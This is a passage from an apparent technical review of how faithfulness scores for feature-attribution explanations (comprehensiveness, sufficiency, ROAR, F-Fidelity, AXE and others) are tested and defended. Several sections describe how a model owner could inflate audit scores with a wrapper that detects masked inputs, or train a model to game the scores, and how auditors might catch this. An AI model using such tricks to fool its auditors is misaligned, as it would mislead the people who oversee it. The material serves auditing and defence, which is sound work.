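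| MultiRC | 0.35 → 0.22 | 0.40 → 0.29 | 0.07 → 0.06 | −0.13 → −0.05 |

The largest fall is on BoolQ, where the comprehensiveness of random search drops from 55.78 to 31.62 points out of 100. Hase and colleagues explain that the scores are easier to optimise when ablated inputs are out-of-distribution, because more selections then push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. If a model responds erratically to fragments, a search through 1,000 of them will probably find some extreme responses. Part of the ordinary models' high scores may have been inflation, even though no one in this experiment was trying to deceive.

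Comparing random search with LIME partly tests this explanation. LIME also runs the model on many fragments, but it doesn't pick the selection with the best score. If searching exploits erratic responses, random search should lose more from the training than LIME does. It did on four of the five datasets in the table and on SST-2, though the difference was large only on BoolQ. On SNLI, LIME lost more. The training also reversed the ranking on BoolQ, where random search scored better than LIME before the training and worse after it. The confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it suggests that unfamiliar inputs can also distort comparisons between methods on one model.

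Another possibility is that the training changed how the models classify. A model trained on incomplete inputs may learn to use many clues instead of a few, so that removing any one group of words matters less. Its comprehensiveness would then fall because it really does depend less on those words. For short SST-2 reviews, Hase and colleagues could try every possible selection, and the highest comprehensiveness any explanation could reach fell from 0.56 to 0.49. This result fits either possibility. Since the two kinds of model have different limits, the drop can't all count as removed inflation.

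The last column of the table shows that the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients, by contrast, improved on all five datasets. Ordinary models seem to lose confidence on many fragments just because they are fragments, which makes an explanation look worse than it is. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, and they seem to have exaggerated the gap between random search and Integrated Gradients.

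Hase and colleagues conclude that it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models for their higher scores. They admit that their method may not eliminate the influence of the seed and the prior. Their confidence intervals combine variation between seeds with variation between texts, so the results don't show how much of the seed's influence remains.

They also think that, after this training, one can comfortably search for whichever explanation scores best. That goes too far if the aim is to find what the model used. De Cao and colleagues had described a model that determines whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small sufficient selection could return a single 8, because that digit alone produces the same answer, even though the model counted all the digits. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault would lie with the objective, not the search. This is a fair defence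 of searching, but it also means that a perfect sufficiency score needn't identify everything the model used, even when every input is familiar.

### Masked fine-tuning

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) extended the training to every level of removal. Its method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each batch whole. For each text in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and replaces each token with a mask token at that probability. It treats the validation data, which are used to decide when to stop training, the same way, so that the chosen model has to perform well on both whole and masked texts.

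They tested it with two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and reported no loss of ordinary performance on any of them. Training needed about twice as many passes over the data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, some runs of the larger model failed to converge, at most three out of five.

No one knows how accurate a good model should be when half the words in a text are masked, so Madsen and colleagues start with texts in which every token is masked. Only the length is left, so a good model should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models fell below this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning reached it.

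For partly masked texts, they use a statistical test called MaSF, which Matan and colleagues developed for images:

1. Run the model on validation texts masked at random, as in training, and record its internal values.
2. Mask a test text according to an explanation, and run the model on it.
3. For each internal value, work out how often the validation texts produced one at least as extreme.
4. Combine these results into one p-value for the text, and then combine the texts into one for the whole test set. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the masked texts are out-of-distribution.

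Masking words according to an explanation matters because a model might cope with random gaps but not with the loss of its most important words. Madsen and colleagues repeated the test for each attribution method and found that masked texts were consistently in-distribution only after masked fine-tuning, with a few exceptions. On one of the artificial tasks, for example, fully masked texts failed the test although the model's accuracy on them was fine. The researchers blame the test, because its validation texts include very few that are almost completely masked.

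Madsen and colleagues stress that passing the test means only that it found no evidence that the inputs are out-of-distribution. The test also doesn't measure how good the model's predictions are, so Madsen and colleagues combine it with measures of performance.

To score an explanation, they mask the 10% of tokens that it ranks highest, recompute the explanation for the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left. The score is the average amount by which classification performance falls below its level under random masking. For the smaller RoBERTa model on SST-2, Integrated Gradients scored 31.8 points. Leave-one-out, which masks each token in turn and records the change in the output, scored 51.6. A beam search for the best masking order scored 56.4, while multiplying each input by its gradient scored −3.7, worse than random. (These are the versions that separate evidence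 for a class from evidence against it.)

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking have become more faithful because the model has been trained to handle masked inputs. This is plausible, but their scores are only weak evidence for it. The beam search looks for the order that maximises the score, and leave-one-out is close to the test's first step, so both would have an advantage anyway. Madsen and colleagues didn't score explanations of the ordinary models for comparison, since they consider such scores invalid.

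### Validity as a condition of faithfulness

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes this kind of training in its definition of faithfulness, which has two requirements. "Agreement" requires the attribution to predict, within a set tolerance, how much the output changes when a feature is removed or the model's internal state is altered. "Validity" requires the model's training to have included such changes or explicitly prepared the model for them. By this definition, a removal test cannot show that an attribution is faithful if training did not prepare the model for missing features.

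Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, built an eight-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. It learns to fill in masked tokens rather than predict the next token, as most language models do, so much of its training text is incomplete. When the developers later trained it to follow instructions, they masked tokens in the users' messages as well as in the model's answers. LLaDA, a similar model, had masks only in the final answer at this stage. The difference matters for attribution because testing which words in a prompt influenced the output requires removing words from the prompt.

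The argument that this improves attributions to input words is based mostly on the design. The paper defines four measures of interpretability, which all concern the human-readable topics that the developers built into the model. None measures whether an attribution correctly predicts the effect of masking a word.

Steerling-8B computes input attributions with Integrated Gradients, which uses the mask token as the reference input and evaluates the model at blends of that token and the real one. The model was trained on mask tokens and real tokens but not on blends of the two, although the paper describes the blends as states on which it was trained. Masking a word in the prompt therefore meets the validity condition, but the attribution method still relies on inputs of a kind not used in training.

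### Familiar inputs are still recognisable

Counterfactual Training, masked fine-tuning and the validity condition all concern whether ablated inputs resemble a model's training data. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper depends instead on whether a classifier can distinguish ablated inputs from natural ones. A model trained on millions of masked texts can still distinguish every one of them from natural text, because the mask token is visible.

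The average film review in ERASER has 774 tokens. If an explanation selects the top 10%, the explanation-removed input contains about 77 mask tokens and the explanation-only input about 697, while the natural input contains none. A program that counts mask tokens could sort the three without error. The wrapped model's predictions on natural reviews would not change, because the program would never mistake a natural review for an ablated one. Hsia and colleagues' detectors avoided this mistake only about 99% of the time.

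The program would still have to infer which class the model predicted for the whole review. Training on masked texts makes this easier, because the model learns to predict the label from the remaining words. No one seems to have published a test of a wrapper on such a model, but nothing in the training would prevent the wrapper from working.

Other replacement functions also leave traces of the removal. With an attention mask, the model receives a list of the positions it must ignore, and any code around the model can read that list. Deletion leaves no marker but produces short or broken texts. Marginalising hides the removal best because it fills each gap with a plausible word, but it was the slowest function in the comparison and had the lowest accuracy. Ordinary models handled the mask token and the attention mask best, but these two are the easiest to detect.

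The MaSF test wouldn't reveal a wrapper, because it examines the model's internal values, which a program that replaces the final output doesn't change. It also compares masked test texts only with masked validation texts, so it doesn't show whether masked texts resemble natural ones.

A model owner can inflate the scores without a wrapper by training the model to give the desired responses to ablated inputs. Chan and colleagues trained classifiers on the two scores, which made ablated inputs familiar to the classifiers. Even random explanations could then reach a higher comprehensiveness than a real method had before the training. Counterfactual Training instead keeps the true label on ablated copies and doesn't reward the model for a high faithfulness score. Training on ablated inputs therefore protects a score from inflation only if the model learns to predict the label from the remaining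 features, rather than to give responses that raise the score.

Read literally, the validity condition doesn't make this distinction, since a model trained to raise its scores was also trained on inputs with missing features. The agreement condition is stricter. A model whose confidence drops to zero whenever a tenth of the words are missing can get an excellent comprehensiveness score, but few attributions would correctly predict the size of every change in its output.

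### Who trains the model, and who checks

This training works best as a defence against accidental distortion of faithfulness scores. A developer who wants to know which attribution method suits a model has no reason to cheat, and the training removes much of the noise from unfamiliar inputs with only a small loss of accuracy. It has to happen before the model goes into use, which Madsen and colleagues describe as a significant limitation because developers often think about explanations only afterwards. They also insist that the model tested should be the one in use. An auditor who fine-tunes a copy would be scoring the copy, and an auditor who can only send queries to the model can't train it at all.

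So the model's owner has to do this training, and may have little incentive to. On BoolQ, Counterfactual Training lowered the comprehensiveness of random search by more than 40%. If a customer or regulator compares scores, an owner who does the training could look worse than a competitor who doesn't. Whoever asks for the scores would need to require the training too.

They would also need a way to verify it. An auditor can mask random words in fresh texts and see whether the model's accuracy declines gradually. This would expose a wrapper that only counts mask tokens, because the model would give the wrong class for most texts with a tenth of their words masked. It might not expose a more selective wrapper that responds normally when random words are masked and changes the output only when the highest-ranked words are missing. Such a wrapper would be harder to build, since it has to detect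 which words are missing. To rule it out, the auditor would have to inspect the code and the training data, or repeat the training independently and compare the two models' responses to the ablated inputs used in the score.

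## Changing the test instead of the model

A regulator that cannot make a company retrain its model can still choose how to score the explanations. Some alternative tests remove features more cautiously, or run a different model on the remaining features. Others avoid incomplete inputs altogether. Whether a wrapper could still inflate the score depends mostly on whether the test runs the explained model on inputs that a detector can recognise.

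### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues named their retraining test ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For each attribution method, the steps are:

1. Compute the method's attributions for every training and test image.
2. Overwrite a fixed share of the pixels in each image, highest-ranked first, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the damaged training images.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the damaged test images. The further it falls, the better the method's score.
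5. Repeat with other shares, and with random pixels as a baseline.

The new models were trained on images with overwritten pixels, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular attribution methods did no better than random selection.

For a fixed set of explanations, a wrapper can't affect this score, because ROAR never runs the explained model on a damaged image. But the score then measures the new models rather than the explained one. The lender's model relies on postcodes, so an explanation that names the postcode is correct. But if missed payments predict default equally well, a new model trained without postcodes will use the payments instead and be almost as accurate, so the correct explanation will get a poor score.

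ROAR is also expensive. Comparing six attribution methods at 19 levels of removal would take 114 new models, even without repeat runs.

The new model can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If a method highlights a whole bird in a photograph, overwriting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the model can learn to classify the outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues identified this leak of class information in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Zheng, Shirani and colleagues explain in *F-Fidelity* (2024) that the pattern of removed pixels can contain enough information about the class to change the result. In ROAR, the leak keeps accuracy high after removal, which makes a good explanation look worse. If the test kept the highlighted pixels and removed the others, the same leak would make an explanation look better than it is.

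Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each chosen pixel with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, then runs the original model on the result without retraining it. The replacement blurs the outline of the removed area. They also proposed judging such tests by whether they rank attribution methods in the same order when the most important pixels are removed first as when the least important are removed first.

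ROAD evaluates the model being explained, which makes it vulnerable to a wrapper again. A large filled area is smoother than a real photograph, so a detector could probably learn to recognise it.

### Fine-tuning a copy and removing less

Zheng and colleagues try to avoid both the cost of ROAR and its leak. Their test, F-Fidelity, needs only one extra model, which never sees an explanation during training:

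1. Copy the explained model, and fine-tune the copy on training inputs from which a random share of the features, up to a limit β, is missing.
2. Obtain explanations of the original model for the test inputs.
3. Remove a random part of the highlighted features, never more than the share β of the whole input. Run the copy on the result.
4. Repeat with new random choices. The score is the copy's accuracy on whole inputs minus its average accuracy on the reduced ones.
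5. Do the same with the features that the explanation left out. This time a small loss of accuracy is better.

The limit matters most in the last step. With β at 10%, the test can remove at most 77 tokens from an average film review in ERASER. The ordinary explanation-only input omits about nine times as many.

The two results resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they measure correctness instead of confidence. A prediction that is wrong both before and after the removal adds nothing to either result, although an auditor may want that prediction explained.

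To check whether the test works, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose true order they knew. They took explanations from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise. (One dataset used smaller steps.) A good test should rank the six versions from least to most noise. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order over all levels of removal. A score of 1 means the right order and −1 means the reverse, with signs converted where necessary. Plain removal is the ordinary, uncorrected test. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that removes a random part of the features but doesn't fine-tune the model.

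| Data and original explanation | Features removed | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared | Highlighted | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, Grad-CAM | Highlighted | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared | Highlighted | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM | Highlighted | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
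| Boiler sensor readings, Integrated Gradients | The others | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| SST-2 film reviews, Integrated Gradients | Highlighted | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR does badly in both Grad-CAM rows. On CIFAR-100, it ranks the explanations almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest first. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the leak and to possible trouble in training the new models. Grad-CAM usually highlights one compact region, so noise also scatters the removed pixels across the image, which may lower the new models' accuracy more than removing a single region would.

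F-Fidelity has the best or joint best result in all six rows, but R-Fidelity matches it in four. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing fewer features at random. Fine-tuning helped in the two hardest cases.

Plain removal did just as well on text. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models often handle missing words well, and recommend the simpler scores for them. They suggest first checking how quickly a model's accuracy falls as more of the input is masked. This is reasonable advice for ranking explanations of a single model that hasn't been altered to inflate its scores. But the size of a score still isn't trustworthy, since Hsia and colleagues inflated scores on text, and Counterfactual Training also changed text scores substantially. Telling an explanation from a noisier version of itself is also easier than choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients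 when neither is known to be right.

Under idealised assumptions, F-Fidelity can also help choose how many features to count as the explanation. Suppose a group of equally important features matters more than all the others, and the attribution method ranks that group first. As the explanation grows, the score for removing highlighted features rises until the explanation includes the whole group. Once the limit on removal applies, adding more features dilutes the important ones with unimportant ones, and the score falls. The turning point then shows the size of the important group. Zheng and colleagues prove this rise and fall for explanations based on Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantities that SHAP approximates.

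A wrapper's effect would depend on what the auditor copies. If the auditor fine-tunes only the underlying network, the copy has no detector and the wrapper is useless. If the detector stays in place, its task is harder than before, because both kinds of test input are now nearly complete. Counting the missing tokens would help only if the detector had the auditor's settings. If a model's strategic responses are built into its own weights, fine-tuning on true labels would probably weaken them, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test such a model. The auditor also needs the model's weights and suitable training data, which a company may refuse to provide.

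### Keeping the same amount of information

An explanation can inflate some scores just by marking more words as important. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two scores for models such as Llama, which generate text one token at a time.

The scores, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than keeping the top 10% of tokens. It sets the internal representations of the remaining tokens to zero. Soft-NS is higher when the model's next-token probabilities stay close to the original ones. For Soft-NC, the test reverses the probabilities of keeping tokens, so that important tokens are the most likely to be zeroed, and a larger change in the model's probabilities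 is better.

A method that gives high importance to most words therefore keeps most of the text. On film reviews from the IMDB dataset, random importance scores kept an average of 80 words and got a Soft-NS of 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept 18 and got 0.089, while attention kept 17 and got 0.052. The model was unaltered, and the random explanations scored highest because they kept over four times as many words.

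Huang and Chan correct for this in their own versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC:

1. Choose a target share π of the text to keep.
2. Raise all of an explanation's importance scores to the same power, and choose that power so that their average equals π.
3. Remove tokens at random according to the new scores, and measure the change in the model's output. Average over 15 random draws.
4. Repeat for values of π from 5% to 95%, and take the area under the resulting curve.

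Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, average 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, which average about 0.32. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps fewer words.

With this correction, random explanations had the lowest average sufficiency of nine methods on both Llama and Mistral, the other model in the experiment. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because on the short SST-2 reviews random explanations scored highest of the nine methods on one model and second highest on the other. Huang and Chan note that the real methods beat random selection only when π is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the model needs the extra context or the methods rank the top words wrongly.

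Some comprehensiveness values on BoolQ also exceed 2. The score divides each change by the effect of erasing the whole input, so in these cases removing part of the text changed the model's output more than twice as much as removing all of it. This suggests that the model still responds oddly to zeroed tokens, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text. A wrapper could recognise a zeroed token even more easily than a missing word, so controlling the amount of text offers little protection against wrappers.

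### Replacements that look natural

Altered inputs should be harder to detect when they resemble real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, provide some evidence of this for tabular data. They repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment, in which a detector tells real records apart from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP create. The detectors were 99% accurate on LIME's records and between 71% and 85% accurate on SHAP's, which stay closer to the real data.

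Less accurate detectors also disrupted the model's ordinary predictions. On a dataset of German loan applicants, the detector for SHAP mistook so many real records for altered ones that the model departed from its intended predictions on 17% of the real records, which an owner would find hard to hide. Carmichael and Scheirer also describe two variants of these methods, Neighborhood SHAP and EMaP, that create more realistic records and reduce the effect of the manipulation.

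Natural-looking replacements are harder to produce for text, because a plausible filler word may reverse the meaning. A test would then have to separate the effect of removing the old word from the effect of adding the new one.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use changes of meaning differently. They look for a small edit that should leave the correct class unchanged but makes the model change its prediction. They argue that the model's reasons must then have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. The test has four steps:

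1. Search for such an edit, either by replacing words with close synonyms, by misspelling them, or by changing names, places and numbers.
2. Keep the edited text only if the model gives its new prediction at least 70% confidence.
3. Run the attribution method on both texts.
4. Compare the two rankings of the tokens. The distance is 0 if they are the same, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if one is the reverse of the other.

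Manna and Sett call the average distance "adversarial sensitivity". The table compares it with the two ERASER scores for a BERT classifier on SST-2. Higher is better in every column.

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sensitivity, synonyms | Sensitivity, misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
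| Gradient × Input | 0.22 | −0.27 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | −0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

LIME and SHAP do well on all the scores, but the other methods' rankings vary from score to score. For example, Gradient beats Gradient × Input on both ERASER scores but comes last on sensitivity. The third kind of edit, changing names, places and numbers, is harder to assess because it succeeded on fewer than 1% of the SST-2 texts.

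Manna and Sett present their test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness, and the distance measure shows why. Random rankings for the two texts are unrelated, so random explanations should score about 0.5, which is far better than Gradient's score and close to that of Integrated Gradients.

The high values may also arise because attribution methods often explain whichever class the model predicts. If "great" counts 0.6 towards "positive" in the first text, it counts about 0.6 against "negative" once the prediction has changed. In a two-class task, the signs of all the words can flip even if the model treats every unedited word as before. Attributions from methods that record only the size of each word's effect would hardly change. This could explain why Gradient does so badly, and why nearly every other method's sensitivity fell on news articles, which have more than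 two classes. If so, the test partly measures whether a method uses signs.

A wrapper would have little direct effect on this score because the edited texts are complete and mostly read like natural ones. It could interfere with the search, which chooses which words to edit by deleting them or replacing them with an "unknown" token and observing the result. It could also change LIME's and SHAP's explanations, since both methods use incomplete texts. But neither effect gives the owner a simple way to raise the score. The bigger weakness is that a good score is only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

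### Scoring without ablated queries

AXE, a score for tabular data, uses only the predictions that the model makes for real records. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that the quality of an explanation shouldn't depend on the model's behaviour outside its normal data. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, perhaps for different reasons.) They score each explanation as follows:

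1. Run the model on every record in the dataset and store its predictions.
2. For the record to be explained, take the few features that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Using only those features, find the records most similar to this one.
4. Guess the model's prediction for this record from its predictions for those neighbours.
5. Repeat for all records. The score is the share of correct guesses.

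If an explanation attributes a loan decision to the applicant's postcode, AXE compares the applicant with others from similar postcodes. It gives the explanation credit if the model made the same decision for most of them. AXE chooses a separate comparison group for each explanation, so the features it uses can differ between applicants.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE against PGI and PGU, the two prediction gaps from *OpenXAI*, on ten models for credit and criminal-justice data. Each model based its decisions about real people on a protected attribute such as race or gender, but its outputs on altered records made LIME or SHAP highlight a different feature. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single important feature. A good score should always rank the protected attribute above the features highlighted in its place.

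| Score | Models on which it failed | Correct explanation, first credit model | False explanation, first credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI (higher is better) | 3 of 10 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| PGU (lower is better) | 7 of 10 | 0.486 | 0.536 |
| AXE (higher is better) | 0 of 10 | 1.000 | 0.680 |

AXE scored the correct explanations at least 0.955 on every model and the false ones no more than 0.765. PGI and PGU failed because they use altered records, and these models respond differently to those. The models were built to mislead explanations rather than to raise scores, but the result also applies to a scoring wrapper, which can't change AXE scores as long as it leaves predictions on natural inputs unchanged.

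The test was also easy for AXE because each model's predictions depended on a single feature. The correct explanation identified that feature, so records with similar values for it nearly always had the same prediction. Explanations of a model that combines twenty features would be harder to score from the top one or two.

AXE shares EVAL-X's main weakness, since it can reward an explanation for naming a feature that predicts the model's output but that the model doesn't use. Rawal and colleagues say that a score should favour different explanations for models that reach similar predictions by different mechanisms. AXE can't do this if the models give the same answer for every record, because the same explanations then get the same score for both models. Telling such models apart requires inspecting them or running them on other inputs, as removal tests do.

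An owner could also choose explanations to suit the score. For each applicant, a program could try every feature and report one for which the applicant's neighbours received the same decision. This would require no knowledge of how the model works. It resembles the attack in which Hsia and colleagues tried tokens on copies of EVAL-X.

It isn't clear how AXE would work for long texts. Few reviews, for example, contain the same ten important words, so a review's nearest neighbours might not be very similar to it. Rawal and colleagues limit their claims to tabular data.

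### Detecting a model that treats altered inputs differently

Instead of replacing the removal test, an auditor could first check whether the model responds suspiciously to altered inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer developed such a check to protect explanations from LIME and SHAP, not to protect faithfulness scores. It needs only the model's decisions, without its confidence or its code:

1. Collect real records and the model's decisions on them.
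2. Give any new record a normality score based on its neighbours among the real records. The score is near 1 if the closest ones received the same decision as the new record, and near 0 if they received a different one.
3. Compute this score for a separate group of real records and for altered copies of them.
4. Compare the two groups. If the altered records look much less normal than the real ones, flag the model.

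The table gives the size of that gap for honest models and for models with a detector. Larger gaps are more suspicious.

| Dataset | LIME: honest model | LIME: with detector | SHAP: honest model | SHAP: with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida (COMPAS) | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German loan applicants | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

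The check can separate all the honest models from the others. Any threshold between 0 and 0.12 works for SHAP, but the threshold for LIME has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because even an honest model responds unusually to records far from real data. Carmichael and Scheirer could find that narrow range because they knew which models were honest. An auditor with one unknown model doesn't know whether it is honest, so the result for LIME is much less useful in practice.

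The check needs little data. On COMPAS, about 1,000 altered records were enough for stable results, and using only 10% of the real records hardly reduced its accuracy. A second procedure discards the altered records that look abnormal and draws new ones before computing the explanation. With this procedure, race again appeared among the most important features on COMPAS.

The same idea would be harder to use to protect a faithfulness score. A review with the explanation removed is still very similar to the original, so a wrapped model that gives it the opposite class would look abnormal. But an unwrapped model may also change its prediction after losing the words that mattered, and comprehensiveness is supposed to reward this. The check couldn't tell an inflated score from a deserved one using only the inputs in the score. It would also do little to detect inflated sufficiency, since the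 wrapper usually raises the confidence of the class the model already predicted.

### The defences compared

No defence both resists a wrapper and directly tests what the explained model uses. ROAR and EVAL-X resist wrappers by running another model, and AXE does so by using only predictions on unaltered inputs. ROAD and the retained-information scores test the explained model more directly, but they rely on its outputs for altered inputs.

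The table also includes the defences from earlier sections. Cells marked "R" are based at least partly on reasoning. The other cells report an experiment or restate the procedure.

| Defence | What it blocks | Could a wrapper still raise the score? | Main cost | Model it really evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised AOPC | Differences in the range of scores that honest models can reach | Yes, if it responds selectively (R) | About a minute of computing per 100-token text | The explained model |
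| EVAL-X and STRIPE-X | Many explanations that encode the label | No, if the explanations stay fixed (R) | Training an evaluator, and a further model for STRIPE-X | The evaluator |
| Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning | Much of the distortion from unfamiliar inputs | Yes (R) | Extra training by the owner, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy | The explained model, after the extra training |
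| ROAR | The collapse in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs | No, if the explanations stay fixed (R) | A new model for each method and level of removal | The new models |
| ROAD | Part of the leak from the shape of the removed region (R) | Probably, if a detector can recognise filled areas (R) | Filling in the removed pixels | The explained model |
| F-Fidelity | Wrong rankings of noisy explanations, mainly for images and sensor data | Not if the auditor copies only the underlying network (R) | Fine-tuning one copy, which requires the weights | The fine-tuned copy |
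| Retained-information scores | Higher sufficiency from keeping more words | Yes (R) | 285 reduced inputs per text for each score (R) | The explained model |
| Adversarial sensitivity | High scores for explanations that barely change when the prediction does | Not easily (R) | A search for edits that change the prediction | The explained model, on pairs of complete texts |
| AXE | False explanations of ten models that respond differently to altered records | No, if natural predictions stay the same (R) | Needs many real records, and so far suits only tables (R) | The explained model, through its predictions on real records |
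| Anomaly detection | Hidden use of a protected feature, in tabular data | Yes, if honest and strategic drops look alike (R) | About 1,000 extra queries, and a threshold that is hard to set | The explained model |

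## How to check a reported faithfulness score

Most of these defences need the model's weights, extra training or a different test. A reader of a paper or audit usually has only the published scores and perhaps some access to the model, but can still make six checks, listed here roughly in order of effort.

| Check | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask how many models the authors scored, and who controlled them | A ranking of different models, or one party supplying model, explanations and score | Published advice on comparing models; the question of control is inferred |
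| 2. Obtain the three average confidences | They don't reproduce the two scores | Inferred from the definitions |
| 3. Compare the scores with their possible range | A score close to its limit | The range comes from Hsia and colleagues, the warning about confident models from Ralinirina and colleagues |
| 4. Score random explanations on the same model | Random tokens score almost as well as the method | Published practice |
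| 5. Train a classifier to tell natural inputs from ablated ones | High accuracy, which leaves room for inflation | The classifier comes from Hsia and colleagues; using it as a check is inferred |
| 6. Repeat with another replacement function and other seeds | The ranking of methods changes, or the scores collapse | Published experiments; their use against a wrapper is inferred |

Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure on a manipulated model.

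### One model or several, and who controlled them

A reader should disregard a paper's ranking of different models by faithfulness score unless the scores are normalised, as Edin and colleagues advise. Even without normalisation, the paper's rankings of attribution methods on a single model are usually still usable.

Only someone who can change the model before the test can add a wrapper, so it matters who controlled the model. If independent researchers scored a public model with public code, deliberate inflation is unlikely, and the other checks are mainly useful for finding accidental inflation. If a company supplied the model, the explanations and the score, an auditor should rerun the attribution method on the exact model that produced the score. With LIME, a wrapper would probably change the explanations.

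LIME samples at random, so its explanations vary between runs. Running it twice with different seeds shows the auditor how much variation is normal. A much larger difference between the auditor's explanations and the published ones suggests that the published ones came from another model. This comparison can't detect a wrapper when the explanations are attention weights, because the wrapper leaves them unchanged.

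### The three confidences behind the two scores

Two scores can't show how confident the model was on each kind of input. A reader should ask for the average confidence on natural inputs, explanation-only inputs and explanation-removed inputs. Both scores are plain differences, so the definitions also hold for averages. One can therefore work out c, the average confidence on natural inputs, in two ways:

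c = average confidence on explanation-only inputs − sufficiency

c = average confidence on explanation-removed inputs + comprehensiveness

The two results should agree. They should also agree across attribution methods, because c depends only on the model and the natural texts. Hsia and colleagues published enough figures for the original Movies model to try this:

| Method | Explanation-only confidence | Sufficiency | c | Explanation-removed confidence | Comprehensiveness | c |
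|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.886 | −0.11 | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.18 | 0.998 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.910 | −0.08 | 0.990 | 0.730 | 0.26 | 0.990 |
| LIME | 0.987 | −0.01 | 0.997 | 0.613 | 0.38 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.648 | −0.06 | 0.708 | 0.948 | 0.01 | 0.958 |

Attention gives a c of about 0.997. The printed scores have only two decimals, so each estimate can be off by about 0.005. Within that margin, a single value of 0.994 fits all six estimates for the three real methods.

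The random row fails because its two estimates, 0.71 and 0.96, can't both be the average confidence of one model on the same reviews. The likely cause is that the row repeats BoolQ's scores, as it already did in the 2023 preprint.

The error matters to anyone who uses the row as a baseline. The printed sufficiency of −0.06 for random explanations is better than attention's −0.11 and Integrated Gradients' −0.08, so both methods appear to do worse than chance. If the confidences are right and c is 0.994, random explanations had a sufficiency of about −0.35 and a comprehensiveness of about 0.05, and every real method beats them on both scores.

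A mismatch like this isn't proof of manipulation, because it can also come from a copying error, different test texts, or a different definition of the score. Scores that match may still be manipulated, since the true confidences of a wrapped model would also reproduce its scores.

If the authors won't provide the confidences, the scores still limit c, which can't be lower than comprehensiveness or higher than 1 minus sufficiency. For the wrapped BoolQ model with LIME, the scores of 0.73 and 0.26 place c between 0.73 and 0.74. For the original Movies model with LIME, c could be almost anything above 0.38, so in ordinary cases the scores can't replace the confidences.

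### Where the scores lie in their range

If c is known, comprehensiveness must lie between c − 1 and c, and sufficiency between −c and 1 − c. A value outside these limits means the paper contains an error or uses another definition. For example, some papers score the model's raw output before it is converted to a probability, and these limits don't apply to those scores.

Attention's comprehensiveness on Movies was 18% of its maximum with the original model and about 90% with the wrapped one. The higher figure needs an explanation because long reviews contain so much redundant evidence. On short texts, a high value can be legitimate. For example, Hase and colleagues' unwrapped SNLI models reached 0.87.

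A score can also have too little room to be useful, as with LIME's sufficiency on Movies, which a better method could hardly improve.

Ralinirina and colleagues audited malnutrition models and blamed overconfidence for the flat removal score of their XGBoost classifier. They advise auditors to check for severe overfitting before auditing explanations, and to treat the scores with caution if they find it. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, gave every feature an importance of zero for some records on which this classifier was nearly certain. An auditor should count such cases, since any ranking of features with equal importance is arbitrary.

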